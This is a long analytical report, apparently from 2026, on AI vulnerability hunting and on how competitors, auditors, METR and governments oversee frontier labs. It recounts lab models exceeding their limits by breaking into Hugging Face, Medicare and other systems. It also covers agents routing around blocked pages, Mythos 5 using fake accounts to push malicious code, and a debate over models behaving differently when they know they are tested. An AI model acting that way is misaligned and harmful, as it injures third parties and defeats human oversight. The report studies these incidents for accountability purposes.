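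A company could have the safest model on the market and still lose a lawsuit alleging that the model harmed someone, because plaintiffs do not need to prove anything about competitors' models. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google, which allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. American courts can order defendants to hand over internal documents, so these suits may also reveal test results that a company chose not to publish.

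## AI models search everyone's software, 2026

In 2026, labs and their customers used AI models to search ordinary software, such as browsers, operating systems and web forums, for flaws that developers could then patch. Finding such flaws had always been slow, skilled work. By the spring, a model could read a program, guess where it might fail, test the guess and produce a working attack with very little guidance.

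### When searching costs almost nothing

In the hypothetical example of companies A and B, A didn't look for the shared flaw or the serious but technical one because each search cost $200,000, more than finding either flaw was worth to A. If an AI model cuts the cost of a search to $4,000, A will look for all four flaws, since even the least rewarding is worth $60,000 to it. The public benefit of each search will then also exceed its cost, even for the embarrassing but nearly harmless flaw. A may still keep quiet about the shared flaw and fix only its own product.

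A's motive can still do damage later. Suppose B receives 100 valid reports a month and has the staff to fix 40. If A sets a deadline for the embarrassing flaw, B will probably fix that one early and delay fixing a more serious flaw that nobody has publicised. Schoen suspected that vendors already gave Project Zero's reports this kind of priority.

Sistany argues that fixing flaws has become the constraint, and cites figures on flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Organisations had 527.3 million instances of these flaws, up from 295.8 million a year earlier. The median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days, but that figure covers only the instances that were closed. Organisations left 16 percent of these flaws untouched, up from 12 percent.

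AI can also write patches, and recent research systems produce a plausible one for more than 80 percent of the flaws in some standard benchmarks. But those flaws come with a known trigger and a working set of tests, so somebody has already done much of the diagnosis. Sistany thinks most of the cost lies in making sure a patch breaks nothing else, adapting it to older versions and getting customers to upgrade, though he says he knows of no published cost breakdown that would settle the question.

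### Anthropic gives its competitors a tool

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model's ability to find vulnerabilities came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, as Anthropic had not trained it specifically for that task. The company decided that this ability made the model too dangerous to release to the public. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Schneier and David Lie, called it sensible to start with the largest vendors, because they could patch their software before attackers caught up.

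The twelve launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. IBM joined in May. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for using the model and promised to donate $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations at the launch and about 150 in June, without naming them.

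Anthropic gave the model to two of its AI competitors, Google and Microsoft, for work on their own products and on open-source software, which many companies share. Glasswing therefore shows what companies find in their own code with a competitor's tool, but not whether Google would search Microsoft's code fairly or what it would publish.

### More disclosures, about as many attacks

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), by an economist at Queen Mary University of London, provides the best evidence on the results. It uses the public catalogue where vendors and researchers register vulnerabilities to compare the 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. None of the Chinese firms could join Glasswing, because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025.

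His main equation is

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

where N is the number of flaws published in a firm's products in a month. The firm effect allows for the fact that Microsoft always has more than a small router maker, and the month effect removes changes common to all the firms. β then measures how much faster disclosures grew at the Glasswing firms than at the Chinese ones once the Glasswing firms had the model. Mosk estimates β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures more than doubled. The average Glasswing firm had disclosed 29 flaws a month before the launch, so this comes to about 36 more per firm each month.

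Flaws with a high potential impact increased most, to about two and a half times the earlier level. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as those that a crash reveals. The extra flaws were also mostly new. The median wait between registration and publication fell from 75 days to 22, whereas clearing a backlog would have meant long waits.

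Publishing so many flaws could have helped attackers, so Mosk counted how many of the flaws appeared in two catalogues of known attacks. For the period until the end of May, he also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, such as banks and chipmakers, because attacks on Chinese products tend to come to light later.

| Change at the Glasswing firms | Against Chinese firms | Against 26 large non-Chinese firms |
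|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share exploited within a month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6% (not significant) |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7% (not significant) | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share already under attack when published | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |

The share of flaws that attackers exploited fell by 0.9 points from 1.4 percent, a large drop that Mosk calls suggestive rather than established. Only eight Chinese flaws in the main comparison were exploited within three months, against 59 at the Glasswing firms. More importantly, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the Glasswing firms' newly published flaws a month both before and after the launch. Before the launch, the 13 firms published about 380 flaws a month, so attackers exploited about 1.7 percent of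 them. If publications rise by two thirds and attackers exploit the same number, the share drops to 1.0 percent.

So attackers were not using the extra flaws, and publishing them does not seem to have changed that. This is good news about disclosure, but it does not answer Rescorla's question of how much fixing such flaws helps users. The benefit may come later, since attackers had probably prepared most of the year's zero-day attacks before April. The figures are also consistent with a moderate rise or fall in attacks.

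Vendors fixed flaws as quickly as before. Mosk checked this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outsiders' findings to vendors and records the dates, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributions, which pass fixes on to users, still took a median of one day. These figures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed and disclosed, a weakness Sistany also noticed in the patching data. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. The 13 firms disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take nearly two years.

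### Where the outside researchers went

Mosk also followed 7,237 researchers outside the Glasswing firms who were credited with at least one flaw in 2024. They had no access to Mythos Preview, and some were now competing with it to find the same flaws. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that code, relative to one who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. These researchers were just as likely to be active in any given month, so they seem to have moved to other code instead of giving up.

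If so, the program also helped companies outside it. But the change per person is small, about one fewer Glasswing flaw every two years, and it may partly continue a drift that began in 2025, before anyone had the model.

Outsiders reported roughly three times as many flaws to the Glasswing firms as before. Most of that increase came from people with no credits in 2024. The firms' own staff went from finding about four published flaws per firm each month to 32, but this accounts for only about a third of the total rise. The newcomers may have been using publicly available AI models, in which case part of the increase has little to do with Glasswing. Comparing with Chinese firms removes that part only if newcomers were equally interested in Chinese products.

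The comparison has other problems. Chinese vendors are smaller and work under stricter disclosure rules, although Mosk found no sign that the rules or their enforcement changed around the launch. A test using a pretend launch date a year earlier showed no effect, which is reassuring. Measured against the non-Chinese firms, the increase is much smaller, at about 40 percent, but that comparison stops in May, before the largest rises. According to Amodei, Anthropic held its Mythos-class models back from general release only until June, so the later months may partly measure the difference between firms that could buy Anthropic's newest models and firms that could not.

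Mosk counts each flaw under the firm whose product has it, regardless of who found it. If Google's Project Zero reports a flaw in an iPhone, the flaw is added to Apple's total. His data therefore include some research by competitors, but his results do not separate it from other outsiders' work. He also cannot see how many users installed the fixes.

### OpenAI and Z.ai report other companies' flaws

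OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) announced rules for reporting flaws in other companies' software. The rules set no deadline because OpenAI expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix.

Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer checks each report, including AI-generated ones, before OpenAI sends it privately to the vendor. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it can publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor does not respond or act diligently, or if publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public interest. It generally does not take part in bug bounty programmes. It also checks whether it uses the affected product itself, in which case it has its own reason to want a fix.

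The human check should spare vendors some of the false alarms that automated searches produce, and the open timetable can give volunteers who maintain free software more time to fix flaws. But the policy also covers commercial software, which could include a competitor's. Google's Project Zero gives every vendor 90 days, so a vendor can tell when Google has treated it differently. OpenAI could wait a year before disclosing a partner's flaw and only a month before disclosing a competitor's without breaking its rules, and it reserves the right to depart from them.

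In one public example, OpenAI reported flaws in Artifactory, a program for storing software packages, to its vendor, JFrog, which is not an AI competitor. OpenAI's models had found the flaws and used one of them to escape from a test in July 2026. The release notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight vulnerabilities, according to Willison (2026).

The Chinese lab Z.ai claimed a much larger total in August. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Broadcom owns VMware, so Z.ai's findings may have added to the Glasswing total in Mosk's study.

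Z.ai published the figure on a new disclosure site the day it announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. It gave selected security partners early access, delayed releasing the model's weights for two weeks, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. The delay was much shorter than Anthropic's, and once the weights are public, Z.ai cannot control what people do with them.

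According to Mosk, Chinese rules forbid researchers to publish details of a flaw before a fix exists or to share them with any foreign organisation except the vendor. If the rules cover Z.ai's work, the company cannot pressure a slow vendor with a publication deadline, as Project Zero does, or ask CERT/CC, the American coordination centre, to help with a vendor that ignores its reports.

### Three researchers and a rival's model

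In 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, an Indian firm that sells security tools, began looking for flaws at companies that develop frontier models. On 25 July they broke into OpenAI's systems and reached its internal code with the help of Anthropic's Claude. By contrast, the flaws that OpenAI reported to JFrog and those that Axios describes among Z.ai's findings were not in another frontier lab's systems.

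*Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) describes how the researchers combined two flaws. One was in a component that processed images for Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's help forum. The other was in OpenAI's login system, and it let them into the ChatGPT accounts of people who had signed in to the forum, including staff. To prove their access without reading anything sensitive, they used an employee's account to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's code. The work took less than 72 hours.

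Claude Opus 4.8 had found the image flaw, but the researchers could not turn it into a reliable attack. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the researchers had one working overnight. OpenAI fixed its login flaw about 14 hours after the researchers' first report and later paid them $6,500.

The repair took longer for everyone else. Debian, the operating system on which Discourse built its standard package, had not yet passed on the fix for the image component. When Hacktron published its account in September, it still had to urge people who ran their own Discourse forums to rebuild them, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). The median fix took a day in Mosk's figures, which include Debian, so an important fix can be delayed even when the median is fast.

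Hacktron sells security tools, so it gains from having broken into OpenAI, and OpenAI's bounty was probably a minor part of its reward. Its motive resembles a competitor's, except that it has no model of its own to protect and could have published the same finding about Anthropic. The published accounts describe Anthropic only as the maker of Claude, the tool Hacktron used, but the headlines presented the episode as Claude against ChatGPT. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) is one example, although the article itself explains that the work was part of a bug-hunting programme. Anthropic got publicity for both Claude's ability and its danger, though it had not chosen the target.

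### The dispute over Mythos as marketing

Many of Schneier's readers thought the Glasswing announcement was an advertisement. One compared it with OpenAI's claim in 2019 that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. Schneier and Lie thought Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly, but complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". Anthropic had publicised a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and 181 working attacks on Firefox, compared with two from its previous leading model, but had not said how often Mythos raised false alarms.

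Anthropic reported that security contractors had agreed with Mythos's severity ratings in 89 percent of 198 cases. That figure does not show how many reports people had to discard beforehand. Schneier and Lie point to research in which similar models found nearly every real flaw but also reported plausible ones in code that had already been fixed. If Mythos does the same, companies will need skilled people to sort its reports and will save less than its successes suggest.

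Most of the 10,000 flaws that Anthropic's partners found had to stay secret until fixes were ready, because publishing them earlier would have helped attackers. This meant that Anthropic could advertise the total long before outsiders could check it.

By June the Glasswing firms were disclosing more than four times as many flaws as in an average month of 2025. This supported the claims about Mythos. One reader had argued in April that there was no evidence for them because there was no flood of critical patches, which was a fair test. Government testers also found the model exceptional. On an American test of how well models turn known flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview completed a simulated takeover of a company network in three of ten attempts,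 though nobody was defending the network.

Schneier and Lie noted that Aisle, a security company, had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. This weakens the claim that only Mythos could have found those flaws, although a flaw is easier to find once it has been announced. Schneier later argued in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that nothing in OpenAI's July incident was exclusive to the frontier models of OpenAI or Anthropic. If he is right, restricting access to such models gives defenders less time than Anthropic's announcement implied.

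OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in calling Mythos a stunt, soon made a similar announcement. It kept its own GPT-5.4-Cyber from the general public, citing its dangers, and in May launched Daybreak, a programme to help organisations find and patch flaws, which The Hacker News (2026) compared with Mythos. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that AI was making old weaknesses easier to exploit and that defenders "need to move now". This agreement from a competitor counts less in Anthropic's favour than it normally would, because OpenAI was selling the same kind of protection and gained from the same alarm.

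The criticism about who received the model is harder to answer. Anthropic alone decided whose software to defend first, and it chose large American firms. Schneier and Lie worried about hospital equipment, industrial controls and regional banks, and wanted access for academic researchers and experts in those fields. Mythos would probably search the unusual software used there less well without specialists to guide it. One reader replied, correctly, that each additional group with access makes misuse more likely, which is also why the choice of recipients matters so much.

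Another reader wondered whether customers and insurers would favour companies in the programme. If they did, Anthropic could be giving some of its competitors an advantage over others. Outsiders cannot tell which ones, because Anthropic did not name most of the later recipients. OpenAI was not among the 13 named organisations.

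## Rivals, auditors and governments as overseers of frontier labs, 2026

In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training broke into other organisations' computers. The incidents were serious, easy to explain and embarrassing, so exposing them would have been very useful to a competitor. If commercial rivalry were enough to make labs oversee one another, competitors should have discovered at least some of them.

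### Who discovered the incidents

| Incident | Finder | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July | The victim | Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June | The lab | OpenAI reviewed its past runs |
| Claude models break into three organisations, from April | The lab | Anthropic reviewed its past tests after OpenAI's disclosure |
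| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a fourth organisation, January | The lab | Anthropic was gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator |
| Claude Mythos 5 affects real people during a British test | A government body | The UK AI Security Institute was running the test |

None of the published accounts credits a competitor with any of these discoveries.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it before anyone knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) said its security team had also noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two teams made contact. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

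Most victims did not notice anything. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending hacked into the Medicare portal and took public and non-public data. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody there read the message for a day and a half. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the agency about a breach it had already documented, while Google's Project Zero gives vendors seven days to fix a flaw that attackers are already using.

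Anthropic opened its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and searched about 141,000 test runs. It found that three Claude models had broken into three organisations. Axios's *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* describes one case in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

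In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which included the January break-in. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). OpenAI contributed to the discovery of Anthropic's incidents without investigating Anthropic. It admitted a problem of its own, and Anthropic checked whether it had the same one.

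Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AISI found Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute had made this harm possible by deliberately connecting the model to the internet, its standard practice at the time. The institute and Anthropic later published separate investigations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because the models realised they were being tested.

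Five incidents at two labs are a small sample, and it leaves out incidents that nobody discovered. Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* points out that the number of known incidents depends partly on whether anyone went back to look. A lab with a clean record may not have searched. Judging OpenAI and Anthropic by their incident counts could therefore discourage the reviews that found most of the incidents.

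### What a competitor could have seen

OpenAI's agents left many public traces. Some agents used urlquery.net, a security service that opens a web address on request and records the visit, to reach pages they couldn't open directly. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traces such activity back to at least 6 March. On that day, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested them directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, and finally packed a small program into a web address.

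The researchers also found attempts to hack three providers of public data, including an Australian health institute. They linked the attempts on two of these providers to agents that OpenAI had acknowledged as its own, by comparing targets, tactics and timing. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), they used records from a Portuguese web archive to add failed attempts against the US Department of Education and Canada's national archives.

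Another team, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) at the forensics start-up Asymmetric Security, investigated the agents in only 48 hours over a weekend, using public data. They found, in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, that the agents had got into some staging environments, the private copies of websites that developers use for testing. Asymmetric Security counted 55 targeted websites, according to Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*.

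A competing lab could have started the same kind of search in the spring, since the traces go back to March. Unlike these teams, it could have checked its own logs to rule out its own agents. Perhaps no lab thought to look. Asymmetric began only after other people's reports, and such records are much easier to find once somebody has said where they are. A lab may also have hesitated to publish evidence of misbehaving agents when its own might have been doing the same.

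Even a diligent competitor would have missed the most serious parts of these incidents. Cable and colleagues saw only failed attempts, although an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal. Some of the agents' methods erased records or made them inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues could not rule out access to sensitive data. Outsiders could briefly see Anthropic's malicious package, but not the transcripts that explained it.

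The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself in its August risk report. A competitor could not have discovered the gap, because anyone testing Claude as a customer in those months would have met working filters.

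### Access, motive and the right to publish

Overseers other than competitors differ mostly in what they can see and whether they may publish it. A hired auditor, such as Trail of Bits at Perplexity, works under contract for the company it examines. An embedded evaluator works inside the lab for longer but belongs to another organisation.

| Overseer | Access | Expertise | Motive | Freedom to publish |
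|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor | Usually a customer's | Very high, since it builds similar models | Gains if the lab looks bad, but may protect flaws it shares | Wide, but it may lose access or provoke retaliation |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract grants, sometimes before release | High in its own field | Wants to be hired again | Depends on the contract |
| Embedded evaluator | Close to an employee's | High, but the team is small | Wants to be trusted and to keep its access | Can publish conclusions, but the lab may redact details |
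| Government institute | Models without their usual safeguards, if the lab cooperates | High in areas such as cyberattacks | Public safety, within government policy | Can publish its own account |

In 2026, access to evidence mattered much more than motive. Competitors had the strongest motive to publish bad news about OpenAI and Anthropic, but they had almost none of the evidence. The two labs had good reason to hope their reviews would find nothing, but they had the transcripts. The British institute had the transcripts of its own tests, and Hugging Face could see its own servers.

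### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has come closest to having the access that the labs themselves have. In a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the danger from agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the results. The contract that OpenAI and Anthropic later abandoned would not have covered unreleased models, so the two companies had already given a neutral evaluator more access than they were willing to give each other.

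METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risks of automating AI research but thought the evidence for it was inadequate. Anthropic planned to revise its report, and METR published its review from both before and after considering those changes, so readers could see what the criticism had altered.

A later review had weaker terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for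 confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic would probably have used its veto there if it meant to block criticism, though reviewers who know about a veto may soften a draft before the company sees it.

By the time that review came out on 20 October, Anthropic had agreed to better terms for future work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would receive "employee-like access" and publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees began working at Anthropic, with company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

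Within three weeks, the new terms led to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A competitor could not have made that criticism, because it depended on extensive internal data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

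In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could not check it. METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is believable, since a lab that learned how Anthropic speeds up its research could copy the method, but it also means that competition between labs limits what the public learns from a neutral evaluator. A second evaluator or a government institute could read the redacted passages and judge whether secrecy was necessary, without showing them to any competitor.

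Before METR's team moved into Anthropic, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the team could not restrain the company. METR has few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given them. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. Gyges also objects to Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

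The comparison with banks goes too far, because METR can tell the public that a threshold may have been crossed but can't order Anthropic to stop. However, the October and November reviews contain conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic, which counts against the idea that METR is too close to the company to criticise it. Nobody can yet judge whether the arrangement would survive a finding that threatened a major release.

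### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

An outside evaluator also depends on employees who will talk to it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

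The three fired researchers accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety and feared that its messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. OpenAI denied that it had fired them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed.

Whoever is right, the dispute exposes a weakness in outside evaluation. Employees who are unsure which answers could get them fired will say less than those with written permission to speak. METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face incident that summer, wants investigators of such incidents to be able to interview staff, read complete transcripts and run the models involved, according to The Decoder. An agreement with an evaluator could give employees written permission to discuss everything within the evaluator's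 remit and make the evaluator responsible for keeping secrets.

### Auditors by the end of the year

In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent auditors or evaluators. The White House set deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

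Awkwardly, a company may settle its auditor's terms a month before the standards exist. The fight over antivirus testing was about such terms, including who chose the test conditions and whether the vendor could see the test plan. Anthropic's criteria are a reasonable start. It wants evaluators who have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. An auditor with one large AI client would have trouble meeting the last condition.

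Besides METR, Anthropic was working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face's head of policy, Irene Solaiman, said that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would also let different auditors run at least some of the same tests. Without that overlap, reports by different auditors on different companies could be impossible to compare, however much access the auditors had.

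### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so a lab that buys access to a competitor's model and tests it alone faces little antitrust risk. But two labs that exchange findings about dangerous abilities, or agree to delay a release until they have fixed a shared flaw, could be accused of restraining competition.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes how unclear antitrust law discourages AI companies from cooperating on security. A researcher who finds a risk that affects another company's model may need a lawyer's approval before contacting that company, and the legal analysis can take a long time. Federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. Companies can ask the agencies for an opinion in advance, but the answer often takes months. An agreement to delay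 model releases is riskier still, because a court might treat it as an agreement to limit output, which can be illegal whatever its purpose.

The Frontier Model Forum, through which some labs share information, has the same difficulty. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to recognise distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Membership is also narrow. It includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not SpaceXAI or any start-up.

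Antitrust law is probably not the only obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without any special exemption, and in 2026 their lawyers got as far as a contract. A company that does not want to help a competitor may also find antitrust a convenient excuse. The Just Security article concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may play a part. Its authors helped develop the legislation they recommend, so they have an interest in presenting the law as the central problem.

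### How the Schiff and Banks bill would work

On 23 July 2026, senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, and two sponsors in the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would exempt some cooperation on AI security from antitrust law. It follows a 2015 law that did the same for sharing information about cyberattacks. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, lists 14 supporting organisations, and Google is the only frontier lab among them.

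The U.S. Senate bill titled the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* defines six covered risks. The first is theft, distillation or weaponisation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security. The second is substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons. The third is serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and the fourth is a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system. The fifth is AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these. The sixth is weak protection against unauthorised access, if it creates one of the other risks or benefits one of the four countries.

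The bill would let companies exchange information or assistance, including software, data and staff, to address a covered risk without telling the government first. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, but only after sending the Justice Department a written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction, which would not need the department's approval.

If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove on the balance of probabilities that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to deal with the risk. Any other purpose would have to be insubstantial. A company that received information would also need internal controls to limit the use of that information for anything else. Even if the companies met that burden, the attorney general could get an injunction by showing that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

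Applied to the flaws that labs have found in one another's models, the definitions give uneven results:

| Subject of the exchange | Would the bill probably cover it? |
|---|---|
| A model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon | Yes |
| An agent that evades its developer's monitoring | Yes, if it substantially weakens oversight |
| Large-scale distillation by a Chinese lab | Yes, if it significantly threatens national security |
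| A prompt injection that leaks one customer's email | No, unless it creates one of the larger risks |
| A model that encourages a user's delusions | No |

Several of the most useful results of the 2025 exercise, on sycophancy and false statements, would fall outside the exemption. Exchanging such results would not become illegal, but lawyers would have the same doubts about it as before. Requiring an exclusive purpose could cause trouble even for covered risks. If OpenAI learned from a joint test that Claude handled questions about weapons better, and improved its own product, a court would have to decide how much of the purpose had been commercial.

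A looser test, however, makes the exemption more useful to companies that want to avoid competing. Suppose labs A and B both plan to release new models in March. They agree to wait until June because the models could help with cyberattacks, and they notify the Justice Department. The danger is real, but each lab also earns three more months of income from its old model without fear that the other will overtake it. Customers wait three more months for the new models, and whether they benefit from the delay depends on what the labs do in that time to reduce the danger.

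The bill's exemption for exchanging information expressly excludes price-fixing, dividing up a market and boycotts. The paragraph containing that exclusion doesn't mention agreements to delay, for which the main safeguards are the advance notice and the companies' burden of proof. The notice would stay secret, so customers and smaller companies might not know there was anything to challenge. Publishing a short summary once the restriction ended would reduce this risk without alerting attackers to the danger while it remained.

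Smaller firms could use the exemption too, but the bill does not require the large labs to include them. An agreement to delay might help an outsider catch up, but an exchange of warnings could put it further behind, because members would fix their models weeks before an excluded start-up heard about the attack. NSS Labs had accused antivirus vendors of using an industry body against outsiders. If the Frontier Model Forum relied on the exemption, requiring that warnings also go to non-members who can keep them secure would address much of the concern.

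### When a competitor's laxity becomes an excuse

Rivals can also affect a lab's safeguards without testing anything. The Future of Life Institute found that some companies had made their promises to pause depend on what competitors do. The argument for such conditions is fairly strong for some dangers. If one company sells a capable model without filters, somebody who wants help with a weapon can use that model, and a competitor's strict filters may prevent very little harm.

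But a condition of this kind gives lab A a second use for research on lab B's model. Suppose A tests B's model with 100 dangerous requests and gets help with eight. A could report the results to B, or publish them and embarrass B into improving. It could also cite them as grounds for weakening its own filters, which would please its customers and would not hurt its reputation if its framework had allowed the change in advance. B could then cite A's weaker filters as grounds for weakening its own. To prevent this, a framework could require an outside evaluator to confirm the weakness in the competitor's model, and require the lab to give the competitor time to fix it before relaxing any of its own safeguards.

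Safety frameworks can also leave out the settings where incidents begin. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI complained that Anthropic had created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents took place largely in internal tests and training runs, which competitors were least able to observe. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

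Labs can also use safety against competitors by asking for rules that competitors would find harder to follow. Suppose a law required an annual audit costing $10 million. A lab with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on the audit, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20 percent. The rule might still be worth having, but the large lab would gain from it even if it weren't.

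In September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for regulation and independent testing while their companies prepared to go public. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to want to set the terms for their own safety rules (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of human extinction suited the companies better than talk of hacking incidents or military use.

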